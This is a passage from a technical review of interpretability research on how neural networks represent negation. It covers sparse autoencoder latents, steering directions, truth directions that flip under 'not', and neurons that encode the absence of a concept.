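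p + su + tw + …

where p is a fixed point, u and w are directions, and s and t can be any numbers. For days on a circle, p would be the centre, and u and w would span the plane of the circle. Changing s and t then changes the day, while p keeps the subject on days of the week. The paper introduces methods for finding such subspaces in a language model and for measuring their precision and recall, that is, whether a subspace contains only the concept and whether it contains all of it. It also describes steering by sampling points from the subspace, which produces varied outputs that are all related to the concept.

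For "not Monday", one could sample from the subspace and discard any points close to Monday. The remaining points don't form a subspace, because the region around Monday is missing. An affine subspace can therefore represent what negation usually keeps, which Hermann and colleagues call the domain, but some other mechanism has to exclude Monday.

### Why a sparse autoencoder splits an axis

Suppose temperature is an axis along a unit vector d, with hot texts at +3 and cold texts at −3, and the constant in an SAE's reconstruction is 0. A latent with the vector d reconstructs the hot texts with a value of 3. It would need a value of −3 for the cold texts, but latent values in a standard SAE can't be negative. The SAE needs a second latent with the vector −d, which reconstructs the cold texts with a value of 3.

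If the constant moves to −3d, a single latent can rebuild the cold texts with a value of 0 and the hot texts with a value of 6. The better solution depends on the data, because training penalises large values to keep most latents inactive. The table gives the average penalty per text for three invented datasets, in which texts at 0 don't mention temperature.

| Texts at −3, 0 and +3 | One latent, constant at −3 | Two latents, constant at 0 |
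|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 3.0 | 0.3 |

In the first row, for example, the single latent has a value of 3 for 20% of the texts and 6 for another 20%, which averages 1.8. The last row is the most realistic, because most texts have nothing to do with temperature. In that row, splitting the axis makes the average total latent value ten times smaller.

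Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives the general rule for data along one dimension. When the penalty is small, one latent is enough if more than half of the data are at one extreme. Otherwise the best solution has two latents pointing in opposite directions. A third never helps, even if some of the data form a separate cluster far out on the axis. Dorrell's simulations matched the predicted switch from one latent to two.

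In more dimensions, the number of latents depends on how many separate rays from the constant are needed to reach all the data. Dorrell trained an SAE with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents became active, one for each arm. By the same reasoning, if the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around the constant, they would get seven latents, none of which would represent "not Monday".

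The theory describes an idealised SAE that always finds the best values for its latents, which real SAEs only approximate. But Dorrell also cites evidence from language models. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs trained on Gemma 2 had latents that were active on 10% to 50% of the data and formed pairs with opposite vectors. The pairs disappeared when they used an SAE that allows negative values.

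Separate latents for "hot" and "cold" are therefore not evidence that the network has two concepts, since an SAE would produce the same pair from a single axis. A single latent can also mislead. In the first row of the table, the only latent is inactive on cold texts, has a value of 3 on texts that don't mention temperature, and 6 on hot ones. Someone who took "inactive" to mean that a text didn't mention temperature would be wrong about 60% of the texts.

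### Allowing negative values

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposes a change to TopK, a common type of SAE that keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK keeps the k values furthest from zero, whatever their sign. If the values are 3, −5, 1 and −0.5 and k is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5. A single latent can then represent both ends of an axis. In sentences that differ by one word, one AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

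Zhu and colleagues trained the different types on four small language models and report that AbsTopK usually rebuilt the activations more accurately. They also used latents to steer two of the models towards safer behaviour, and compared this with difference-of-means steering. The table gives the results for one layer of each model. HarmBench measures safety here and MMLU measures general knowledge. Higher scores are better on both.

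| Method | Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | Qwen3-4B, MMLU | Gemma2-2B, HarmBench | Gemma2-2B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 52.2 |
| TopK | 78.2 | 75.2 | 70.2 | 48.5 |
| AbsTopK | 81.3 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 51.0 |
| Difference of means | 80.6 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK did better than TopK on both measures, and about as well as the difference of means. Of the four layers Zhu and colleagues tested, the difference of means was safer in three, by at most 1 point, and AbsTopK was safer in one. But these scores only measure movement towards safety, so they don't show that the latents work in both directions. As evidence that they do, Zhu and colleagues cite a benchmark called SCR, on which AbsTopK also did well, although the benchmark's reliability was questioned in a 2026 audit.

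They suggest that a negative value can encode a concept's "negation or semantic opposition". Negation and opposition are different, and the example of "man" and "woman" illustrates only opposition. If negative values meant "not a man", the latent would also have to be negative for chairs, since a chair is not a man.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design, in which each latent can be positive or negative. A latent is zero when its input falls within a range around zero that the SAE learns during training. If every feature belonged to an opposite pair, such an SAE would need only half as many latents as an ordinary one, so the researchers compared 16,384 signed latents with 32,768 ordinary ones. They ran the comparison at three points in a middle layer of each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B.

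With about 64 latents active at a time, the smaller signed SAE rebuilt the activations almost as well as the larger SAE, or better. The share of the variation it explained was between 0.008 lower and 0.022 higher. The share of its latents that were never active was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

Part of this could come from having fewer latents rather than from the sign. The signed version still had fewer inactive latents than ordinary SAEs of the same size in five of the six comparisons. It also reconstructed activations more accurately at the output of the multilayer perceptrons in both models. So the sign saves space, at least in some parts of a network.

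### Do the two sides of a latent belong together?

One signed latent can save space by representing two concepts even if they are unrelated. For example, a dataset might contain only recipes, at s, and train timetables, at t. If the constant is halfway between them, at (s + t)/2, a single latent along s − t can reconstruct both, with a positive value for recipes and an equal negative value for timetables. Its direction is the difference of means between two kinds of text that merely don't occur together.

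Wieciech and colleagues checked how often this happens. They sampled 150 latents that used both signs and collected 12 passages for each side. Two language models, which weren't told where the passages came from, described each side and classified how the two sides were related.

| Source of the two sides | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Signed latents | 64% |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% |
| Pairs of ordinary latents with nearly opposite vectors | 63% |
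| Sides from different latents, paired at random | 65% |

The judges found a clear opposition in only 2 of the 135 signed latents on which they agreed, or 1.5%. One of the two had plural nouns for concrete, countable things on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other. The judges found no clear opposition in the random pairs, but the difference is too small to mean much.

The count may miss some real oppositions because the judges were imperfect. They agreed with each other moderately, and when the researchers split passages from the same side of a latent into two halves, the judges called the halves related only 75% of the time. They could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the signed latents. But both judges recognised all four clear oppositions that the researchers had planted as a check, so they could probably have spotted obvious cases such as hot and cold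 if these had been common.

Wieciech and colleagues conclude that training joins whichever features are most negatively correlated in the data, and that only a few of the resulting pairs are opposites people would recognise. The latent for "man" and "woman" shows what a signed latent can do, but it isn't typical of those in this study. We can't tell from either design how many concepts a network has, because two ordinary latents may divide one axis and one signed latent may combine two unrelated features.

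### What happens when we subtract a direction?

Subtracting a direction for "hot" could make a model write about cold things, stop it from writing about temperature, or make its text worse. The result depends on the contrast set and on where the activation starts. The two-number network shows this dependence for a full-strength subtraction.

| Start | Subtract hot minus cold, (2, 0) | Subtract hot minus unrelated, (1, 1) |
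|---|---|---|
| Hot, (1, 1) | (−1, 1), cold | (0, 0), unrelated |
| Unrelated, (0, 0) | (−2, 0), no such text | (−1, −1), no such text |
| Cold, (−1, 1) | (−3, 1), no such text | (−2, 0), no such text |

From a hot text, the first direction leads to the opposite and the second to a neutral state. From the other starting points, both lead to activations that no text produces. The later layers were never trained on such activations, so the output could be an exaggerated version of "cold" or get worse. Results for one kind of prompt may therefore not carry over to another. For instance, when Nguyen and colleagues removed negation by subtracting its direction, they started from sentences that contained a negation.

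The strength of the intervention matters too. If we ignore higher powers of the strength β, the change in a token's log-probability is

change = βA + β²B

where A and B depend on the prompt, the token and the direction. Replacing β with −β reverses the first term but leaves the second as it was. Small pushes in opposite directions therefore tend to have opposite effects. With large pushes the second term can dominate, and both directions then change the output in the same way, for example by making every sensible continuation less likely.

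Wieciech and colleagues measured this in the same two models. They pushed latents to high positive and high negative values and compared how the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens changed. Their score is 1 if the two pushes have exactly opposite effects and −1 if they have the same effect. Signed latents averaged 0.83 overall and between 0.52 and 0.97 at each of the six places tested. AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Random directions of the same length scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because both pushes mostly made the predictions worse. So equally large pushes in opposite directions don't always have opposite effects.

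Wieciech and colleagues also tested pairs of ordinary latents with nearly opposite vectors, raising one latent and then the other. These pairs scored between −0.38 and −0.71, which they take as evidence that such a pair doesn't act as a single axis. But if the two vectors were exactly opposite and the pushes were equally large, raising the second latent would be the same as lowering the first, and the pair would score the same as a signed latent with that vector. The low scores must therefore come from vectors that weren't opposite enough or from pushes of different sizes. The scores apply to these particular pairs and don't show that splitting an axis always changes how it works.

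A high score doesn't mean that the two pushes produce opposite concepts either. The signed latents in this test came from the same sample in which the judges found almost no oppositions. A latent that joins recipes and timetables would score close to 1 if a positive push made "flour" more likely and "platform" less likely, and a negative push did the reverse. The score also covers only the next token. Over a longer text, a model that starts out slightly more likely to write "platform" might go on to write about trains, return to its original subject or lose coherence.

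## Does a direction for truth still work when sentences are negated?

A truth direction computed only from affirmative sentences can fail on negated ones. In some layers, it scores false negated sentences above true ones almost every time. Computing the direction from equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences usually fixes the ranking, because it cancels a component whose sign flips with "not". In the one model for which we have layer-by-layer figures, this component dominates in the early layers and fades by the middle ones.

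### Why truth is a hard test

Inserting "not" into "The city of Paris is in France" makes a true sentence false without changing any other word, so a direction for French cities, or for geography, can't separate the two sentences. A direction for the word "not" can't separate true sentences from false ones either, because "The city of Paris is not in Japan" contains the word and is true.

Let c be 1 if the sentence would be true without any "not" and −1 if it would be false. Let p be its polarity, 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The sentence's truth value t, again 1 or −1, is then

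t = c × p

No weighted sum of c and p can replace this product. Suppose the score w₁c + w₂p + b were positive for every true sentence and negative for every false one. True sentences have either c = p = 1 or c = p = −1, and the scores for these two cases add up to 2b, so b must be positive. False sentences have c = 1 and p = −1 or the reverse, and those scores also add up to 2b, so b must also be negative, which is a contradiction. A layer that represented only the claim and the "not", along separate directions, would therefore have no direction for truth. If a linear probe for truth works on both affirmative and negated sentences, the network has probably combined the two already.

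Negation also helps distinguish truth from likelihood. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the truth of simple statements with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to them. The correlation was 0.85 for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and −0.63 for their negations. France is still the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes they trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true from false statements on datasets where likely statements tend to be false.

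### Consistency, averages and an early failure

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without telling the method which statements were true. They answered each question in a dataset with both "Yes" and "No" and fitted a probe that turns the activation for each answer into a probability of being true. A claim and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be, so the probabilities should satisfy

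p(x) + p(not x) = 1

The method penalises the squared deviation from this condition. Giving every answer a probability of 0.5 would satisfy the condition, so Burns and colleagues added a second penalty, the square of the smaller probability in each pair. This penalty is 0.25 for the pair (0.5, 0.5) and 0.01 for (0.9, 0.1). Averaged across five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

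The condition doesn't identify truth uniquely. If a direction satisfies it, so does its reverse, and Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two labellings. A direction that detects the word "Yes" would satisfy it too. To prevent this, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and did the same for "No". But a direction for what people commonly believe would still satisfy the condition, because people don't commonly believe both a claim and its negation. The two members of each pair also differ in their answer, not in whether a sentence contains "not", so these results don't show that the probe can handle negated sentences.

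Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a truth classifier on negated statements. They rebuilt an earlier classifier, a small neural network that labels statements as true or false, and trained it on activations from three late layers of LLaMA 30b. The training statements were almost all affirmative and covered subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. On affirmative scientific facts, which were not in the training data, accuracy was between 81.0% and 82.6%. On negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was between 37.3% and 40.8%.

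Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. A classifier that ignored "not" would be right about a negated fact only when it was wrong about the original, which is roughly 18% of the time. These classifiers fell in between, so "not" had some effect on them but too little. Adding the affirmative facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 52.6% and 60.1%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. However, only 550 of the more than 16,000 training statements came from the negated set, so a classifier could fit nearly all of the data while mishandling "not".

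Marks and Tegmark used a simpler probe, whose direction is the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones. They compared the direction that separates true from false statements about cities with the direction that does so for the negated versions. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two directions were opposite in early layers, at right angles in later layers, and aligned in still later layers.

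They explain this with two features, one of which correlates with truth in both sets. The other, which might be something like "close association", as between Beijing and China, correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones. If so, training on both sets should weaken the second feature's influence. Training on both did improve accuracy on other datasets, mainly on negated statements about Spanish words.

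### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a formula. They approximate the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ m + t × g + t × p × f

where m is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity, and g and f are two directions shared by all topics. The general direction g points from false to true whatever the polarity. The flipping direction f points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

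Since t = c × p, the product t × p is c. The flipping direction therefore represents whether the claim would be true without the "not". It gives "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same score, because both mention a city and the country it is in.

Suppose, for example, that g and f are at right angles and f is twice as long as g. The table gives each statement's coordinates after subtracting m, with truth first and truth times polarity second.

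| Statement | Coordinates | Score on (1, 2), from affirmatives | Score on (1, 0), from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The difference of means for the two affirmative statements is (2, 4), which points along (1, 2). This direction separates them by a wide margin, but it gives the true negated statement a score of −3 and the false one 3. The probe is therefore consistently wrong about negated statements rather than at chance, so reversing its answers for them would make it right every time.

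The difference of means for the negated statements is (2, −4). Averaging this with (2, 4) cancels the second coordinate and gives (2, 0), which ranks all four statements correctly.

More generally, affirmative statements give a direction along g + f, and a true negated statement is at g − f. Its score is

(g + f) · (g − f) = g · g − f · f

The result depends only on whether f or g is longer. If f is longer, the direction for affirmative statements points away from the direction for negated ones and ranks negated statements backwards. If f and g are equally long, the two directions are at right angles, and the affirmative direction can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If g is longer, the two directions point broadly the same way, and the affirmative direction ranks negated statements correctly. Marks and Tegmark saw these three cases in this order from early to late layers.

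The direction also depends on the mix of affirmative and negated statements in the training data. If half the statements of each polarity are true, the difference of means points along g + d × f, where d is the share of affirmative statements minus the share of negated ones. In the worked example, a true negated statement then scores 1 − 4d, which is positive only if more than 37.5% of the statements are negated. With 3% negated statements, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's expanded training data, the direction would hardly change. Their classifiers weren't linear, so this doesn't fully explain their results, but it suggests why adding a few negated examples may not be enough.

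The consistency condition also rules out f. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have 2 as their second coordinate, so a probe that used only this coordinate would give each a probability of about 0.88 with the usual logistic formula. The condition requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, but they add up to 1.76.

Bürger and colleagues fitted g and f to activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using affirmative and negated statements on six topics. Along g, the AUC for separating true from false statements across both polarities was 0.98, where guessing would give 0.5. On a topic left out of the fitting, f had an AUC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pattern in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 families.

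They also looked for further directions. After they averaged out the variation unrelated to truth, two directions explained more than 60% of what remained, and these were almost exactly g and f. Adding German translations and sentences with "and" or "or" didn't reveal a third direction of similar importance. In the original activations, however, g and f explained only about 10% of the variation, so most differences between statements are unrelated to either.

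Some sentences don't seem to have a polarity. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along g but not f, as if p were 0. In the older LLaMA-2-13B, however, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements with "larger" separated in the opposite direction from those with "smaller", though in LLaMA-2-70B they separated in the same direction. So replacing a word with its opposite can flip the direction of separation much as adding "not" does, at least in some models.

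### The flip fades in later layers

Bürger and colleagues used one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured the two components in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, f explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and g about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, f's share was falling and g explained more than f.

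If we treat these shares as squared lengths, f is almost twice as long as g at layer 7, as in the worked example. A direction from affirmative statements should then rank negated ones backwards in early layers, fail to separate true from false ones around layer 12 and rank them correctly in later layers. The probes largely matched this prediction. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. Its AUC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4–10, but by the middle layers it worked well on both affirmative and negated statements.

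Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture surface features such as polarity, and that the two-direction structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property. The evidence for a transition is good, but "polarity" is a misleading name for what the early probes detect. A direction that only detected "not" would give all negated statements about the same score, so its AUC on them would be near 0.5. An AUC near 0 means that the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, which requires information about the underlying facts, such as whether Paris is in France. The early layers therefore seem to contain the fact but not to have applied the "not" to it yet.

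Zhou and colleagues' experiments fit this timing, since blocking attention around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy on negated prompts the most. The match is only approximate because they used the base model and a different task. But depth doesn't explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers failed on negated facts in layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. This might be because the model was older, the statements were more varied or hardly any of the training examples were negated.

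### Differences between models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that failures like those Levinstein and Herrmann found come from the model rather than the probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUC was above 0.5.

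| Model | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The four types of probe gave similar results in all but the weakest models, which supports the idea that the choice of probe matters less than the model. Bao and colleagues also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes trained and tested on affirmative statements about animals then had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so simple probes evidently can't create a truth direction where the network has none.

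The threshold for success is very low, though. An AUC of 0.51 would count, but a direction that weak would be useless for detecting false statements. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model, chosen for how well it separated true from false statements overall. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues found that g and f were equally strong around that layer. We would expect mixed results across topics there, and a later layer might have passed on all six. So the table may partly reflect how early each model applies "not", rather than whether it ever represents truth consistently.

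*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, July 2026), a study of small models, found that a truth direction built from affirmative statements largely reverses on negated ones in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14, its AUC was 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction g, which averages the affirmative and negated directions, reached 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If g is at right angles to f, the part that changes sign under negation, then f is about 1.6 times as long as g.

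The result shows that excellent performance on affirmative statements doesn't predict how a direction treats negated ones. It doesn't show that the flip persists to the last layer of a small model, because Vicidomini chose layer 14 for how well the affirmative direction worked there, not for its results on negated statements.

He also computed the main direction of the differences within pairs of true and false statements. The pairs included both polarities, but the method used no polarity labels. The result was almost identical to f, with a cosine of 0.959, and had a cosine of only 0.157 with g. He presents this as a way to recover the flipping direction without them.

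The two-direction formula suggests when this should work. If both statements in a pair have the same polarity, their difference is 2(g + f) or 2(g − f), ignoring its sign. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of pair, and g and f are at right angles, the differences vary most along the longer of g and f. The method should therefore find whichever is longer in a given layer. A researcher who used it to look for truth and checked only affirmative statements could easily mistake one for the other.

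### What a balanced average recovers and what it misses

Averaging over both polarities recovers g, a direction that ranks true statements above false ones with or without "not". The researcher doesn't need to know what f represents, because f cancels as long as the two polarities have equal weight. The result also carries over to topics left out of the training data, where Bürger and colleagues found that a difference of means with a fitted threshold classified 92.2% of statements correctly. Their own classifier, which adjusts the threshold for polarity, reached 93.9%, and the method based on the consistency condition reached 84.8%.

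Reversing g gives a direction for falsehood, whereas reversing "hot" need not give "cold". This is because every statement in these datasets is either true or false, so "not true" and "false" are the same thing. (Statements that are neither raise a separate problem.)

Balancing affirmative and negated statements removes only features whose correlation with truth reverses under negation. "The earth orbits the sun" and "The sun does not orbit the earth" are both true and commonly believed, so averaging over them can't separate truth from common belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limitation of their work, which used only uncontroversial statements.

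Classifying statements with a direction also requires a threshold, and a threshold learned on some topics may not work on others. Among affirmative statements about cities, g scored every true statement above every false one. Bürger and colleagues' classifier still labelled about 200 of the false ones as true, because they scored above the threshold learned from other topics. Such a direction can be used to tell which of two statements about cities is more likely to be true, but it can still misclassify a statement judged on its own.

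Truth-related information also exists outside g and f. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it didn't work on other topics. In Vicidomini's tests on affirmative statements, a single direction had an AUC of 0.938 on common facts, close to the 0.989 of a full linear probe. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the single direction had an AUC of 0.638 and the full probe 0.841.

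Some statements require counting as well as remembering facts. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. At layer 25, a probe trained on these statements reached an AUC of 0.82, but a probe trained on a version with two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city statements. Directions from simple facts didn't transfer well to counting either, even though they worked on negated statements at that layer.

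A truth direction that does not depend on whether a statement is negated can still depend on the wording around the statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the new truth directions for simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts were almost at right angles to the original ones. In some layers, the original probes also became much less accurate on the new prompts for simple and negated facts.

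It is also unclear whether models use g to judge negated statements. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to activations and measured how far a model's judgement moved from "false" to "true". A score of 1 means the model became as confident as it is for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means computed from affirmative statements about cities scored 0.77, and including negated statements raised this to 0.85. A direction computed from likely and unlikely text, which is a poor guide to truth, still scored 0.70. But they only tried to change the model's judgement of affirmative statements.

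The worked example shows why steering may be harder with negated statements. "Paris is not in France" is at (−1, 2), and adding (2, 0) moves it to (1, 2). The first coordinate now marks the statement as true, but the second still corresponds to Paris being in France, which would make the negated statement false. Moving it to the position of a true negated statement would require adding (2, −4), which changes both coordinates. Bürger and colleagues leave interventions on the two directions to future work.

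## How can a feature respond to something that is missing?

A negated sentence contains a word such as "not", which a network can process like any other word, but a picture without a cat contains nothing that marks the cat's absence. A neuron can still respond to the absence if something else activates it and a cat would lower its value. The usual ways of interpreting a neuron miss this because they rely on inputs that activate it, which don't contain a cat. Experiments on image models suggest that such neurons help to tell similar classes apart. In language models, the clearest example is a group of features that make an assistant decline to answer unless the question is about something familiar.

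### A negative weight and a source of activation

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define this kind of response by an intervention. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given input if adding the concept, with everything else unchanged, lowers the neuron's value:

value with the concept < value without it

The definition also applies to directions if we use the score instead of the neuron's value. If adding a cat to a picture raises the score on a "cat" direction, it lowers the score on the reversed direction by the same amount, so the reversed direction encodes the absence of cats. But many neurons can't have negative values, and neither can standard SAE latents, so they must respond to an absence in some other way.

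Suppose that an earlier neuron detects cats, with a value x that is 0 when there is no cat and 1 when a cat is clearly visible. Hesse and colleagues' construction gives the next neuron a negative weight on x and a source of positive activation. The simplest source is a constant, here 1:

output = ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output of ReLU(1 − x) is 1 for a picture without a cat, 0.5 for a half-visible cat with x = 0.5, and 0 for a clearly visible cat. Without the constant 1, the output would be ReLU(−x), which is always 0.

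Another concept can supply the positive activation instead. Hesse and colleagues give the example of telling an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel, where it helps to check that the spaniel's features are missing. Let y be 1 if the picture shows a dog, and x now be 1 if it shows a spaniel's snout.

| Picture | ReLU(1 − x) | ReLU(y − x) |
|---|---|---|
| Setter | 1 | 1 |
| Spaniel | 0 | 0 |
| Teapot | 1 | 0 |

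ReLU(1 − x) responds the same way to the teapot and the setter, as strict negation does. ReLU(y − x) is active only for dogs without a spaniel's snout, which is closer to what people usually mean by "not a spaniel". Fruit flies have neurons that work like the second function. They respond to motion in one direction unless there is also motion in the opposite direction, as there is when a predator approaches.

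Encoding the absence of a topic can differ from encoding its negation. Suppose that x is 1 when a text mentions heat and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(1 − x) then outputs 1 for "The soup is on the table" but 0 for "The soup is not hot", because denying that the soup is hot still mentions heat.

### Why the usual methods miss the concept

Researchers often name a neuron after the inputs that give it the largest values. For ReLU(1 − x), where x detects cats, every picture without a cat gives the maximum value, 1. These pictures have no more in common than the non-cats in the Uncat Problem. For ReLU(y − x), the top examples are all dogs, so a researcher would probably name the neuron "dog" and never find out about the spaniels.

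Attribution methods, which divide a network's output among the parts of its input, have a similar problem. One simple method multiplies each part by the slope of the output with respect to that part. The slope of 1 − x is −1, so in a picture without a cat, the contribution of the cat detector x is −1 × 0 = 0, even though adding a cat would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to look for inputs that minimise the neuron's value before the ReLU. In the example, x = 1 and x = 3 both give 0 after the ReLU, but they give 0 and −2 before it. The input with the lowest value then shows the cat. For an SAE latent, a researcher would likewise need the encoder's value before the cut-off, because the latent is 0 on nearly every text.

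The other remedy is to compute attributions for one class on inputs from other classes. For example, attributions for "setter" on pictures of spaniels can show what lowers the "setter" output. If x is 0.5 in such a picture, its contribution is −0.5, and the negative sign indicates that the snout counts against "setter". Negative attributions can also be noise, so they don't prove that a neuron encodes an absence. Adding the concept to an input is a more direct check.

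Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether an image contains a green pixel, then tried both remedies on it. Every image had 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red and blue, and half also had a green one. The output for "no green pixel" averaged 0.22 on images without a green pixel and −0.11 after the researchers added one. Ordinary attributions for this output highlighted only the red and blue pixels, which supply the positive activation. Attributions on images with a green pixel gave that pixel a negative score, and the search for the least activating patches also found green.

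This network has no constants, so an all-black image would give an output of 0 even though it contains no green pixel. The output therefore stands for "other colours and no green", not just "no green". A network can also encode an absence that doesn't help with its task. Here, the output for "green pixel" also encoded the absence of red, because red pixels lowered it even though they carry no information about the class.

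### Do image classifiers rely on absences?

Hesse and colleagues then tested three standard models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They studied the channels in the last layer before classification. A channel is a neuron that the network applies at every position in the image. For each channel, they took the 100 images on which it had the highest values and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table shows the average value across channels.

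| Model | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the average by about 10%, while one of the channel's least activating patches lowered it by 68%. The figures for ViT-B/16, a transformer, aren't comparable because the researchers used the lowest value at any position instead of the average. The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16.

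Hesse and colleagues conclude that most channels encode absences. This is true by their definition, but the definition counts any decrease, and almost any neuron whose value varies has some inputs that lower it. Whether the decreases affect the model's predictions matters more. In ResNet-50, pasting in eight of the least activating patches for an image's most important channel changed the predicted class in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing part of another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented the patches from raising any neuron's value, the rates fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. Inhibition alone can therefore change a prediction, but most of the 84% depended on added evidence.

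Some channels respond to the presence of one class and the absence of a similar one. One channel in ResNet-50 responds to border collies, and the image patches that activate it least show Leonbergers, another dog breed. This could help the network recognise a border collie whose snout is partly hidden. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose three of the eight least activating patches by hand for each example, and the full sets included other concepts.

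### Removing a bias that depends on an absence

A network can also learn to rely on an absence that it should ignore. In a public dataset of skin lesions, benign lesions often appear next to colourful patches, and a model may learn to treat the patches as evidence that a lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this correlation by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They then trained models with different penalties to discourage the shortcut.

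The existing remedy penalises a model when the patch contributes to the output for "benign". The researchers' version also penalises the model when the patch affects the output for "malignant", including by lowering that output. The table gives the average accuracy over benign and malignant images.

| Penalty | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
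| None | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| "Benign" output only | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Both outputs | 89% | 81% | 59% |

The model without a penalty learned little except the patch. Penalising only the "benign" output helped, but the model still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. With both penalties, the model matched the 81% accuracy on images without patches of a model trained without the bias.

Hesse and colleagues take this match as a sign that their method removes the bias. The last column suggests some bias remains, since the model with both penalties recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% with one. The researchers don't report how the model trained without the bias performs on images with patches, so it isn't clear how much of this drop comes from the bias and how much from the unfamiliar patch.

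### Inhibition or a lack of overlap

A neuron that is never active on a concept doesn't necessarily encode the concept's absence. Suppose r is 1 if a text contains a recipe and t is 1 if it contains a train timetable. The table compares a neuron that only detects recipes with a neuron that timetables inhibit.

| Text | ReLU(r) | ReLU(r − t) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1 | 1 |
| Timetable | 0 | 0 |
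| Recipe followed by a timetable | 1 | 0 |

Only the text with both a recipe and a timetable distinguishes the two neurons. In a dataset without such texts, both neurons look like detectors for "recipe and not timetable", although adding a timetable has no effect on the first.

This distinction matters for an earlier method by Mu and Andreas (2020), which searches for a logical expression that matches the parts of images where a neuron is active. The expression can include "not", which means that the neuron's active areas don't overlap with the concept. Hesse and colleagues found that pasting in the concepts this method had marked with "not" inhibited the neurons no more than pasting in random patches. In VGG19, the average value was 2.51 for these concepts and 2.53 for random patches in the same channels. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15.

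### "Elsewhere" features

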